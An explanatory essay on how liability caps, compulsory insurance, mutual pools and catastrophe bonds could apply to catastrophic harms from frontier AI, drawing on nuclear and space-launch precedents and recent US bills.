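Society may have good reason to spend heavily on avoiding a catastrophe, but a company has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it would have to pay for. Liability law determines how much it would have to pay, and a liability cap limits that amount. AI developers already limit their liability to customers by contract. Those contracts do not bind anyone else, so only legislation can cap what a developer would owe to, say, the victims of an epidemic.

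The effect of a cap on the price of insurance depends on the tail index α, which describes how quickly large losses become rare. Suppose harmful events follow a pure power law from $1m upward. The expected payment per event under a cap M, with both amounts in millions of dollars, is

E = 1 + (M^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α)

| Cap | Expected payment, α = 0.8 | Expected payment, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $16m | $2.9m |
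| $1tn | $75m | $3.0m |
| $100tn | $195m | $3.0m |

With an index of 1.5, an insurer could charge almost the same price whatever the cap. With an index of 0.8, the expected payment is infinite without a cap and depends mostly on the cap once there is one. A legislature that set the cap at $1tn instead of $1bn would then raise the price nearly fivefold, even if estimates of AI risk had not changed.

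A liability cap does not reduce the harm, and victims or taxpayers bear whatever exceeds it. Suppose no event can cost more than $100tn, roughly a year of the world's economic output. With a tail index of 0.8, only one event in 250 costs more than $1bn, yet a $1bn cap leaves victims or taxpayers with $179m of the $195m expected harm per event, or 92%. With an index of 1.5, it leaves them with about 2%.

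A cap also changes which precautions are worth buying for a developer. If a developer expects one such event a year, a precaution that halves the frequency saves it $8m a year under the $1bn cap and saves society as a whole about $98m. A developer that considered only its own costs would not pay $20m for that precaution. It would have even less reason to pay for measures that make a disaster smaller, since it owes $1bn whether the damage reaches $2bn or $2tn.

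### Price-Anderson

The longest-running American liability cap of this kind protects nuclear power. Congress created it in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, when it was widely accepted that utilities and reactor suppliers would not enter the business without one. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) lists the current amounts.

Each nuclear site must carry as much liability insurance as insurers will sell, now $500m. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, provides this primary layer on behalf of many insurance companies. The industry layer covers accident costs above $500m, which the owners of all 95 covered reactors promise to split equally, up to $158m per reactor plus a possible 5% surcharge.

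Suppose a release of radioactive material causes $5bn of damage. The pool pays $500m, and the owners owe a further $47m for each reactor. The Act limits their payments to $24.7m per reactor a year, so victims would not receive the last of the money until the second year. The two layers provide at most about $16.3bn per accident, which is also the limit on the industry's liability. Collecting all of it would take nearly seven years.

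If damages exceeded $16.3bn, Congress would decide whether to pay more, and the Act does not specify a source for the money. Damages to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, have passed $90bn. The limit for a similar accident at one American site would be $47.8bn, because each of the three reactors would trigger the industry layer separately.

In return for the cap, nuclear plant owners take on all liability for damage to the public and, after a severe release, give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. All American property and liability policies other than nuclear ones exclude nuclear accidents, so insurers know which policies will cover the losses. They do not know this for AI while most policies neither name nor exclude it.

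Insurers have paid out quickly under the Act at least once. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The pool also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. It spent about $71m in all, including legal costs, although the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. No accident has drawn on the industry layer.

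In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065, and any reactor that comes under it before then stays protected for as long as it operates. Plants whose reactors each produce less than 100 megawatts do not contribute to the industry layer, and their total liability is capped at $560m. NuScale's design would put up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. One policy of at most $74m would cover them all, and the government would pay the next $486m.

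### What the nuclear cap is worth

Critics call Price-Anderson a subsidy because reactor owners pay nothing for cover against damage above the cap. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) fitted a log-logistic curve, which has a power-law tail, to the premiums that insurers charged for the first $160m of cover and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident. They used the curve to value the damage above the cap. For the years before 1982, when the cap was $560m, they estimated a subsidy of $60m per reactor a year.

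Amendments in 1988 raised the cap to $7bn, so less damage would exceed it. The campaign group NIRS restates Dubin and Rothwell's estimate as $32m per reactor a year in 2001 dollars, apparently for the higher cap. It also notes that the federal Energy Information Administration relied on their analysis in 1992.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) replied in a comment, also titled *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the terms of the insurance contracts. They argued that this mistake had inflated the subsidy estimate by a factor of four to ten, which would reduce the $60m to between $6m and $15m.

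The lower, corrected range looks more plausible. If accidents that exceed the cap cost $60bn more than it on average, a subsidy of $60m per reactor-year implies one such accident every 1,000 reactor-years, or about one a decade in a fleet of 95. The corrected range implies one every 42 to 105 years for the same fleet. No American accident has yet exceeded even the primary layer. Part of the $60m may be a charge for bearing risk, though, in which case it would imply rarer accidents.

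Even when the contracts are read correctly, the main difficulty is that premiums reflect only the first few hundred million dollars of damage, while the subsidy concerns damage above the cap. A site with one reactor now pays about $1.1m a year for its $500m of cover. If the whole premium goes towards expected claims, and damage follows a power law from $1m up to a ceiling of $1tn, the same premium is consistent with expected damage above $16.3bn of about $3.7m a year per site if the tail index is 0.8, and about $5,000 if it is 1.5.

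Economists also disagree about what to compare the cap with. Rothwell later concluded that Price-Anderson had involved no direct subsidy, according to Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog. Without the Act, a reactor owner would buy what insurance it could and go bankrupt if the damage exceeded its assets. Victims of an owner worth $3bn could collect roughly that much plus the insurance, compared with $16.3bn under the Act. An article published by the Cato Institute instead counts Price-Anderson among the implicit subsidies to nuclear power and calls for a better argument in its favour. Price-Anderson is a subsidy compared with making companies pay for all the harm they cause, but perhaps not compared with letting them go bankrupt.

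### A return period for rocket launches

Under eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, a set of federal regulations, the operator of a commercial rocket launch must insure for the "maximum probable loss" or prove that it has the money. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses the launches, calculates this amount for each operator. It counts harm to the public with a probability of at least one in ten million, and damage to government property with a probability of at least one in 100,000.

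This is a legal use of an exceedance-probability curve, with the probability measured per launch. If a company launched 100 times a year, its harm to the public would exceed the maximum probable loss about once in 100,000 years, and its damage to government property would exceed the figure for that property about once in 1,000 years. Insurers who plan for a 100-year hurricane use a much less demanding standard.

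The statute caps the insurance an operator must buy at $500m for claims by the public and $100m for claims by the government, or at the amount the world market sells at a reasonable price if that is less. If the FAA calculated a maximum probable loss of $2bn, the operator would still have to insure only $500m.

Federal money may cover claims above the required insurance, up to $1.5bn in 1989 dollars, or about $4bn today. The law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, makes payment depend on Congress providing the money and excludes wilful misconduct by the operator. It covers licence applications received by 30 September 2028.

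The US government had its own reason to help cover damage from space launches. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* explains that, under treaties of 1967 and 1972, a country that launches a space object is liable for the damage it does to other countries. The United States would therefore owe foreign governments compensation even if Congress had promised launch operators nothing. It has no comparable treaty obligation for AI.

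The FAA also bars insurers from refusing a claim because the operator broke the policy's terms or failed to pay the premium. It requires the companies involved in a launch to agree not to sue one another, which reserves the insurance for claims by outsiders.

A regulator would struggle to copy the calculation for AI. Engineers can estimate where a failed rocket's debris would fall and who lives there. For a launch into orbit, the required cover typically ends 30 days after ignition or after the payload separates, while a faulty update to an AI model might go unnoticed for three months. The shape of the tail matters even more. If a regulator made AI developers insure up to the loss that one harmful event in 100,000 would reach, the power-law example above would require cover of $2.2bn with an index of 1.5 and $1.8tn with an index of 0.8. The rule would produce a usable figure only if the regulator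 could estimate losses that rare.

### Trout's nuclear model for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a version of the nuclear arrangement for developers of the most capable AI models. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the use of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or harm to critical infrastructure.

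Trout would make the developer's liability for these events strict, exclusive and limited. Strict liability means victims would not have to prove fault, and exclusive liability means only the developer would pay, not the companies that deploy its model. Insurers could then commit all their capacity to one policyholder without worrying that the same event would trigger policies they had sold to others. The limit would be well above what the developer could pay from its own assets, and the developer would have to buy insurance up to that limit.

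This scheme relies heavily on mandatory insurance. A developer worth $20bn is judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages) for any larger loss, so it has less reason to avoid one. Trout also expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the danger, because more cautious rivals hold back. Insurance would make overconfident developers pay a yearly premium calculated by someone else.

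Trout expects insurers to act partly as regulators. No single insurer could cover such losses, so insurers would have to form a pool, as they did for nuclear power. The pool would have no competitors to free-ride on its safety research. American Nuclear Insurers inspects plants and shares its recommendations with their owners. Another insurer, which the utilities own, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took those warnings to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs.

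Those nuclear safeguards developed among dozens of owners who would all have to pay for one another's accidents. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers. If five of them had to match the $15bn industry layer, each would owe $3bn. For a $200bn total, each would owe $40bn. Trout thinks raising a cap above $200bn would mainly reduce activity without making developers more careful. A disaster caused by one developer's model could also cut the value of all of them, so they might be least able to pay when the money was due.

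Trout offers the $200bn figure as an example and does not measure how spending on safety responds to liability. Even if the figure is right, that does not make it a fair price. With a tail index of 0.8 and a maximum harm of $100tn, a $200bn cap would leave victims and taxpayers to bear 73% of the expected harm.

The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld objects to strict liability for AI harms in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, whose abstract Robinette published. Many victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. If the developer must also insure the same injuries, customers pay for their own policy and, through higher prices for AI products, for the developer's. Strict liability would then help the public only if the gain in safety exceeded the cost of the duplicate insurance.

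The objection is convincing for everyday accidents, where the victim's own insurer can usually pay. It is weaker for a disaster large enough to exhaust or bankrupt those insurers. Price-Anderson avoids some of the duplication because ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. American insurers have begun to add AI exclusions, so an AI law could avoid some duplication in the same way. But the exclusions would leave victims worse off if they took effect before the developers' cover did.

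*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, also uses Price-Anderson as its model but applies it to uses such as medical risk tools and self-driving cars. Private insurers can probably price many of those losses, because they happen often and mostly one at a time. Trout would make the government the insurer of last resort for catastrophic losses that no private insurer could cover.

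### Illinois and the liability shield

American legislators have begun to consider what AI developers should owe for very large harms. In discussing harm from AI agents, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) contrasts liability, a "stick" that deters harm and compensates victims, with immunity, a "carrot" that companies earn by accepting outside audits and disclosing how they work.

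An Illinois bill took the second approach. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, and it was before a committee in April, according to PPC Land. The bill would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", which Fortune (2026) describes as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or more than $1bn of property damage. The protection would cover cases in which an AI helped someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Tolomia (2026) explains in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that a developer would qualify only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

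Unlike a cap, SB 3444 can remove a developer's liability entirely. A negligent developer that caused $900m of property damage could owe $900m, but one that caused $1.1bn would owe nothing. In the power-law example with an index of 0.8, the expected payment per event is $16m under a $1bn cap and $12m under a shield that removes all liability when damage exceeds $1bn. The effect on incentives is larger, because a developer whose model has already done $900m of damage could owe less if the damage passed $1bn.

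SB 3444 would have shielded AI developers from liability for ordinary negligence in the worst disasters, while leaving them liable for smaller harms and for reckless ones. OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez told Fortune that transparency laws should "not provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", which overstates what the bill would have done. Chris Lehane of OpenAI later called the company's blanket support an oversight and denied that it had ever supported the shield, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

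OpenAI later endorsed a different Illinois bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law does not offer immunity in return for these audits. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audit requirement a year later. The penalties punish breaches of the safety rules and are far too small to reflect the cost of a billion-dollar disaster.

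The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, proposes the opposite in a model bill. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models caused. Developers that contributed to the same model would be jointly liable, so victims could recover the full amount from any of them. A company that released a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run and modify it) would remain liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Like Trout, the institute would exempt businesses that use the models. Without a policy limit, an insurer would find this liability hard to price, since a developer could have to pay for another's mistakes and for harm from versions of its model it had never seen.

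### Bills in Congress

Most AI liability proposals in Congress would make developers easier to sue. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would treat AI systems as products, so that people they harm could sue as they would over a defective toy, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's Senate office. A March 2026 draft, the Trump America AI Act, would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm and make them liable if they failed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

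Senate leaders then discussed a narrower law for the most advanced models. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that it would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, named the negotiators as John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who had published no text. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

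House committees had made more progress, approving 11 AI bills over the summer, including one that would require outside audits, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The draft would also clarify who is liable when AI agents cause harm. Insurers would welcome that clarity, even though it would bring more claims, because it would help settle which policy pays.

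Congress could also override state rules, and the Senate draft would do so for AI laws. In June two House members, one from each party, proposed barring states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Depending on its wording, the ban could block state liability shields as well as strict-liability laws. Until Congress acts, most victims would have to sue under existing law. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes such suits as one of the main ways to get compensation in the near term.

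### Who would pay for a $50bn disaster

To compare the schemes, the table applies each one to the same AI disaster, which costs $50bn and is caused by a careless but not reckless developer with $20bn of assets and no other insurance.

| Scheme | Paid by the developer, its industry or insurers | Paid by the government | Not provided for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, no insurance required | $20bn | nothing | $30bn |
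| Price-Anderson's current amounts | $16.3bn | nothing unless Congress votes it | $33.7bn |
| The space launch rules | $0.5bn | about $4bn, if Congress funds it | about $45.5bn |
| Illinois SB 3444 | nothing | nothing | $50bn |
| Trout's scheme, fully insured to $200bn | $50bn | nothing | nothing |

Full liability provides $3.7bn more than Price-Anderson in this example, but victims would have to compete for the money in bankruptcy court, probably after proving negligence. If the developer had $5bn of assets, Price-Anderson would provide more than three times as much as full liability. Trout's scheme does best because it assumes insurance that nobody sells at that scale; after almost seventy years, the nuclear insurance pool offers $500m per site.

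Liability caps can benefit victims, provided they come with compulsory insurance. A cap lets insurers sell cover they would otherwise refuse, and a guaranteed fund can pay victims' living expenses while lawyers argue about the cause. SB 3444 would offer neither benefit because it would require no insurance and create no fund.

It is harder to tell from the nuclear record how liability caps affect incentives, because nuclear owners have other reasons to avoid accidents. Price-Anderson limits what they owe the public, but an accident can also destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars. Owners must separately carry at least $1.06bn of cleanup insurance at each site. They also work under a strict regulator and know that one accident could turn the public against the whole industry. A developer whose model helped somebody start an epidemic might lose customers and face new laws, but it would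 keep its data centres. A cap would therefore remove a larger share of an AI developer's reasons for care than of a nuclear operator's.

Liability caps help insurers most and weaken incentives to prevent harm most when losses are fat-tailed, because any limit insurers could afford would leave most of the expected harm with other people.

Price-Anderson caps insurance and liability at the same figure, but a law could cap only the insurance. It could require a developer to insure its first $10bn of liability and leave it liable for the rest, which it would pay from its own assets until it went bankrupt. The insurer would then have a finite loss to price. Trout's argument that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap applies only to the insured part. Developers and their investors would still have to accept the risk of bankruptcy, which the utilities of the 1950s refused to do, and some might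 decide not to build the most dangerous models.

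## The insurance an AI developer can buy

A law that made AI developers insure their first $10bn of liability would work only if insurers sold that much cover. So far they have offered much less. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300m of cover for new AI risks through the broker Aon. Dey (2025), summarising the story for Reuters, adds that one source thought the real figure was significantly lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face. OpenAI had by then raised $60bn from investors, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), so even $300m of cover would equal 0.5% of that sum.

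OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself, perhaps through a captive insurer. Anthropic has already had to use its own funds. Insurance did not pay all of its $1.5bn settlement with authors, which was five times OpenAI's reported cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

CSIS argues that many American businesses effectively can't undertake an activity they can't insure. The largest AI developers are an exception, since investors have given them enough money to operate with little insurance.

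### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that any single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry "in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurers might also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

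Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits over undisclosed dangers. The passage is therefore poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but the sums involved support what it implies about insurance capacity. Sellers reports that Anthropic has also promised to cover some other parties' legal losses without a cap, and its directors' insurance is getting more expensive.

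A harm of $10tn is plausible. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone above that figure. The table compares a $10tn harm with the money that might pay for it. The figure for Anthropic's funds comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and the one for its possible market value from *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026). Brokers' estimates of the world's reinsurance capital in 2025 differ because they count different things, so the table gives a rough range.

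| Source of money | Amount | Share of a $10tn harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported cover, at most | $0.3bn | 0.003% |
| Anthropic's money on hand | $131bn | 1.3% |
| All the world's reinsurance capital | roughly $600bn to $800bn | 6% to 8% |
| Anthropic's possible market value | over $1tn | over 10% |

Reinsurers could not spend all their capital on one AI disaster, because the same capital backs their hurricane and earthquake coverage. Verisk estimates a 1% chance each year that natural disasters alone will cost insurers $477bn or more.

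### Why a trillion-dollar company can still be judgment-proof

Judgment-proof companies are usually small, but one worth $1tn is judgment-proof against a harm of $10tn.

Suppose such a company has a 0.1% chance each year of causing that harm. The expected harm is $10bn a year, but the owners can lose at most the whole company, so their expected loss is $1bn a year. A precaution that halves the chance is worth $5bn a year to society and $500m to the owners. If it costs $2bn a year, owners who look only at their own money will refuse it, and society will be $3bn a year worse off.

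The owners therefore weigh at most a tenth of the harm, and victims would probably recover much less. A share price mostly reflects expected future profits, which the disaster could wipe out. If victims could collect only the $131bn that Anthropic has on hand, they would get 1.3 cents per dollar of harm. They might also have to share that money with other creditors, since Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800bn.

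A company's owners can choose to consider more than their own losses. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects. That duty could lead Anthropic to buy the $2bn precaution. But it does not specify how much weight outsiders' interests should get, and it does not increase the money available to victims.

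Limited assets are only one reason developers may take too little care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) adds the race for market share, the chance of a government bailout and the fact that rivals can copy safety research without paying for it. Fire insurance shows how an insurer might help with the copying problem. A brick wall also protects the neighbours, so a homeowner who pays for one gets only part of the benefit, while an insurer that covers the whole street gets nearly all of it. Similarly, an insurer that covered every frontier developer would benefit from a safety technique whichever developer used it.

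### A narrow mandate

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if insurers' efforts to prevent harm outweigh moral hazard, which grows with the policy's limit. Insurers try to reduce harm by setting conditions, inspecting, charging riskier customers more and paying for safety research. Insurance is most likely to reduce harm overall when companies were taking far too little care before they bought it.

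Companies already have some market incentive to prevent accidents that hurt their own customers, because customers can leave. The victims of an AI-assisted epidemic might never have used the model, so the developer would lose few sales by neglecting their safety. Trout therefore recommends compulsory insurance only for catastrophic risks. A broad mandate that covered routine losses, with low limits and few restrictions on who provides the cover, would do less good.

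Trout would also bar pure captives, which insure only the company that owns them. If a developer pays $1bn a year to its own captive, the money stays within the corporate group, and the group still bears the loss from a $10bn claim. The captive does reserve some money for victims, but its managers answer to the developer, so they are unlikely to stop it from releasing a model.

The cover would ideally come from a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its policyholders own. No single developer would control the board, and each would have a reason to object if another took risks that could cost it money. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, January 2026) added a fallback in case developers would not form a mutual. The government could require them to have insurance and more or less force insurers to provide it through a joint company. Premiums would probably be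 higher and relations more hostile.

Shipowners have run mutuals of this kind since 1855. Twelve clubs now insure more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (2026). The clubs share claims above $10m and buy reinsurance up to $3.1bn per claim. If that runs out, members must contribute until the total reaches about $9bn. Afroze proposes similar compulsory pools for companies that sell or use AI in finance, healthcare and recruitment. Each pool would pay claims up to $50m, the pools together would pay the part between $50m and $500m, and reinsurers would cover the rest.

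The shipping model suits those users better than it suits the handful of frontier developers. The losses from a bank's faulty trading agent and a hospital's faulty diagnosis are fairly separate, and there are many banks and hospitals to share them.

### What a compulsory premium would change

A rough calculation shows how much a mandate could do through price alone. Suppose the law requires the $1tn company to insure its first $10bn of liability, and the chance of a claim that uses up the policy is 0.1% a year, so the expected payout is $10m a year. If the insurer holds the full $10bn as capital, needs a 10% return on it and spends 27% of the premium on expenses, it must charge ($10m + $1bn) / 0.73, or about $1.4bn a year.

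Anthropic could afford that. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8bn, so the premium would be about 2% of a year's revenue at that rate. Insuring $500bn on the same terms would cost about $69bn, slightly more than the whole year's revenue. Reinsurers could charge less if the same capital also backed hurricane and earthquake cover, though $500bn is most of the capital they have.

If the company halves the chance of disaster, the expected payout on the $10bn policy falls by $5m and the premium by about $7m. The company would therefore get a discount of about $7m for a precaution worth $5bn a year to society. Cheaper capital would reduce the premium but not increase this discount, which depends only on the expected payout. The insurer also has little financial reason to look for precautions, since it would gain only about $5m a year in lower claims.

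The price of a policy with a modest limit therefore can't correct the incentives of a company that could cause $10tn of harm. The mandate works much better for smaller harms. An uninsured start-up worth $1bn takes into account only a tenth of a potential $10bn harm, but a well-priced $10bn policy would make it face the full expected cost.

An insurer's power to refuse cover could matter more than its prices. If a developer cannot legally operate without insurance, an insurer can stop it by refusing cover until it agrees to an audit or a delay. American Nuclear Insurers inspects plants even though it has only $500m at stake at each site, so insurers do more than we would expect from this arithmetic. That may be because inspections are cheap and a serious accident would threaten the insurer's whole line of business.

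### The case against relying on insurers

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, consider liability insurers "unlikely to price coverage for AI safety risks in ways that encourage" safety. Trout quotes them to disagree, but concedes several of the reasons for doubt. A liability insurer pays for lawsuits, so it can reduce its costs by making harm harder to prove. After some cyberattacks, insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing findings with the victim company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence, so nobody learned from the attacks. Trout proposes compulsory incident disclosure and strict liability, which would leave less to gain from hiding evidence.

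Insurers can also underprice risks to gain market share or encourage superficial compliance, and Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz have collected cases of both. A mutual insurer with a monopoly would not face price competition, but it might be lenient with its customers because they own it.

AI progresses so quickly that even a careful insurer's prices are unreliable. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, agents could handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy as at its start. Trout and colleagues also cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters considered their customers' management of AI risk adequate, but in another survey only one business in five claimed to have a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

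Trout answers that insurers can test AI systems cheaply and often, for example by paying people to attack them, whereas nobody can stress a working nuclear reactor to see whether it melts down. Even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage excessive activity, because the premium would rise as the company grew. The $10bn example weakens this argument too, because a premium that mostly pays for capital will rise with activity only if the required coverage limit does.

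Trout's best evidence that insurers can price rare disasters comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while the government's latest estimate was one per 20,000. Trout judges that the insurers were right to within a factor of ten. With today's 95 American reactors, the insurers' rate would imply a serious incident about every four years, and the government's about every 210 years. The insurers' rate would be too pessimistic now, but Trout reports that critical safety incidents have fallen more than tenfold since the 1970s.

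The example supports insurers' judgement of how often accidents happen, but for a kind of machine whose design changes slowly. An AI developer's insurer would have to judge a new system every few months. The example is weaker evidence about the size of the worst accident, because the insurers' payments stopped at a limit.

Several of the people making the case for AI insurance would profit from it. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, although AIUC did not pay for the 2025 article. The contributors to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* include employees of AIUC, the insurers QBE and Generali, and the broker Aon, as well as one person each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Kalinich, the Aon executive who told the Financial Times that insurers lacked capacity for AI developers, also contributed. Contributors other than Trout do not necessarily endorse every claim in the report. A mandate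 to buy insurance would guarantee insurers customers, and a public backstop would relieve insurers and developers of the largest losses. These interests do not make the arguments wrong, and the report does recommend that insurers start excluding AI catastrophes that their policies now cover without mentioning them. But outsiders should check its optimism about what the market can achieve.

### A tower of cover

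Trout and colleagues expect companies that use AI agents to be able to buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and testing. For catastrophes caused by frontier models, they sketch a tower of insurance layers, where each layer pays only after the one below has run out. They call the layers' proportions illustrative and leave a full treatment to later work. None of these layers yet exists for AI at a useful size, so the table gives a comparable arrangement for each.

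| Layer | Who pays | A comparable arrangement today |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | Commercial insurers | $500m for each nuclear site |
| Reinsurance | Reinsurers | $3.1bn for one claim on the shipowners' clubs |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | $1.2bn of widely traded cyber bonds at the end of 2025 |
| Industry pool | All frontier developers | About $15.8bn from the owners of nuclear reactors |
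| State | Taxpayers | The US terrorism programme, which stops at $100bn of insured losses a year |

The private layers add up to about $21bn, or 0.2% of a $10tn harm. Including cover up to the terrorism programme's ceiling raises the total to about 1.2%. An insurance tower built on these precedents could cover a $10bn disaster like NotPetya, but only a small fraction of the far larger losses that set frontier AI apart.

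Even a well-funded insurance tower would pay for only part of the damage. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the 11 September attacks at about $150bn in 2026 dollars, including lost output. Lost lives and property account for $56bn of that, and they attribute most of the rest to fear. In their worst case, an AI catastrophe with $100bn of direct damage costs the economy several trillion dollars, partly because insurers withdraw cover from everyone else. A backstop agreed in advance could reduce the indirect loss by keeping cover available.

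The state could ask for something in return, such as compliance with security rules or a contribution towards the cost. It could also share summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons. No private insurer could produce these scores, and they might improve pricing more than another layer of funding would.

Victims and insurers may want opposite liability rules. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants courts to award larger punitive damages when a catastrophe nearly happens. Suppose an incident had a 1% chance of turning into a $10tn disaster. Damages of $100bn would match the expected harm, and a $1tn company could pay them, whereas it could not pay for the disaster itself. But insurers would find such awards very hard to price, and other scholars propose limiting or banning punitive damages to make AI easier to insure.

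### Can a catastrophe bond reveal the probability?

Some economists and AI researchers hope that catastrophe bonds could give modellers the estimate they lack of how often AI disasters would happen. A developer or its insurer would issue the bonds, investors with private knowledge would trade them, and the interest they demanded would show how likely they thought a disaster was.

The bond first needs a trigger. If it paid out on court awards against the developer, investors might wait years to learn whether they had lost their money. A trigger based on deaths is quicker to check, but if the bond paid out after any epidemic with 100,000 deaths, its price would mostly reflect the risk of a natural one. If the trigger also required that AI had helped cause the epidemic, somebody would have to establish that, perhaps from the records of the company that benefits from the payout.

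A lower trigger would be easier to write and would teach investors more, since smaller incidents happen more often. Suppose a bond pays after a $1bn loss clearly caused by an AI model, and its price implies a 2% yearly chance. If losses follow a power law with a tail index of 0.8, the chance of a $1tn loss is about one in 12,500 a year. With an index of 1.5, it is about one in 1.6 million. The bond would put a price on the $1bn loss, but the chance of a $1tn loss would still depend on the tail index, which nobody knows.

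The likely buyers of AI bonds are the institutional investors who hold hurricane and cyber bonds. Hurricane bonds attract them partly because a storm in Florida rarely moves the stock market. AI bonds would lack that advantage. Trout and colleagues note that the leading AI companies account for about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared, so a disaster that triggered the bond could also sharply reduce the value of the rest of an investor's portfolio.

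That connection distorts the price. Let p be the chance that the disaster happens within a year, and M the value of a dollar to the investor after the disaster, compared with a normal year. An investor puts up $1, receives a payment s on top of ordinary interest whatever happens, and loses the $1 in a disaster. The deal breaks even when

s = pM / (1 − p + pM)

If the disaster leaves the investor's other wealth alone, M is 1 and s equals the probability. If the investor becomes poorer, M rises. Using the utility formula from the climate debate with η = 2, M is 4 for an investor whose consumption halves. In every row below, the true chance of disaster is 1% a year:

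| Investor's consumption after the disaster | Value of a dollar, M | Yearly payment the investor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1.0% |
| A fifth lower | 1.56 | 1.6% |
| Halved | 4 | 3.9% |
| Down to a tenth | 100 | 50% |

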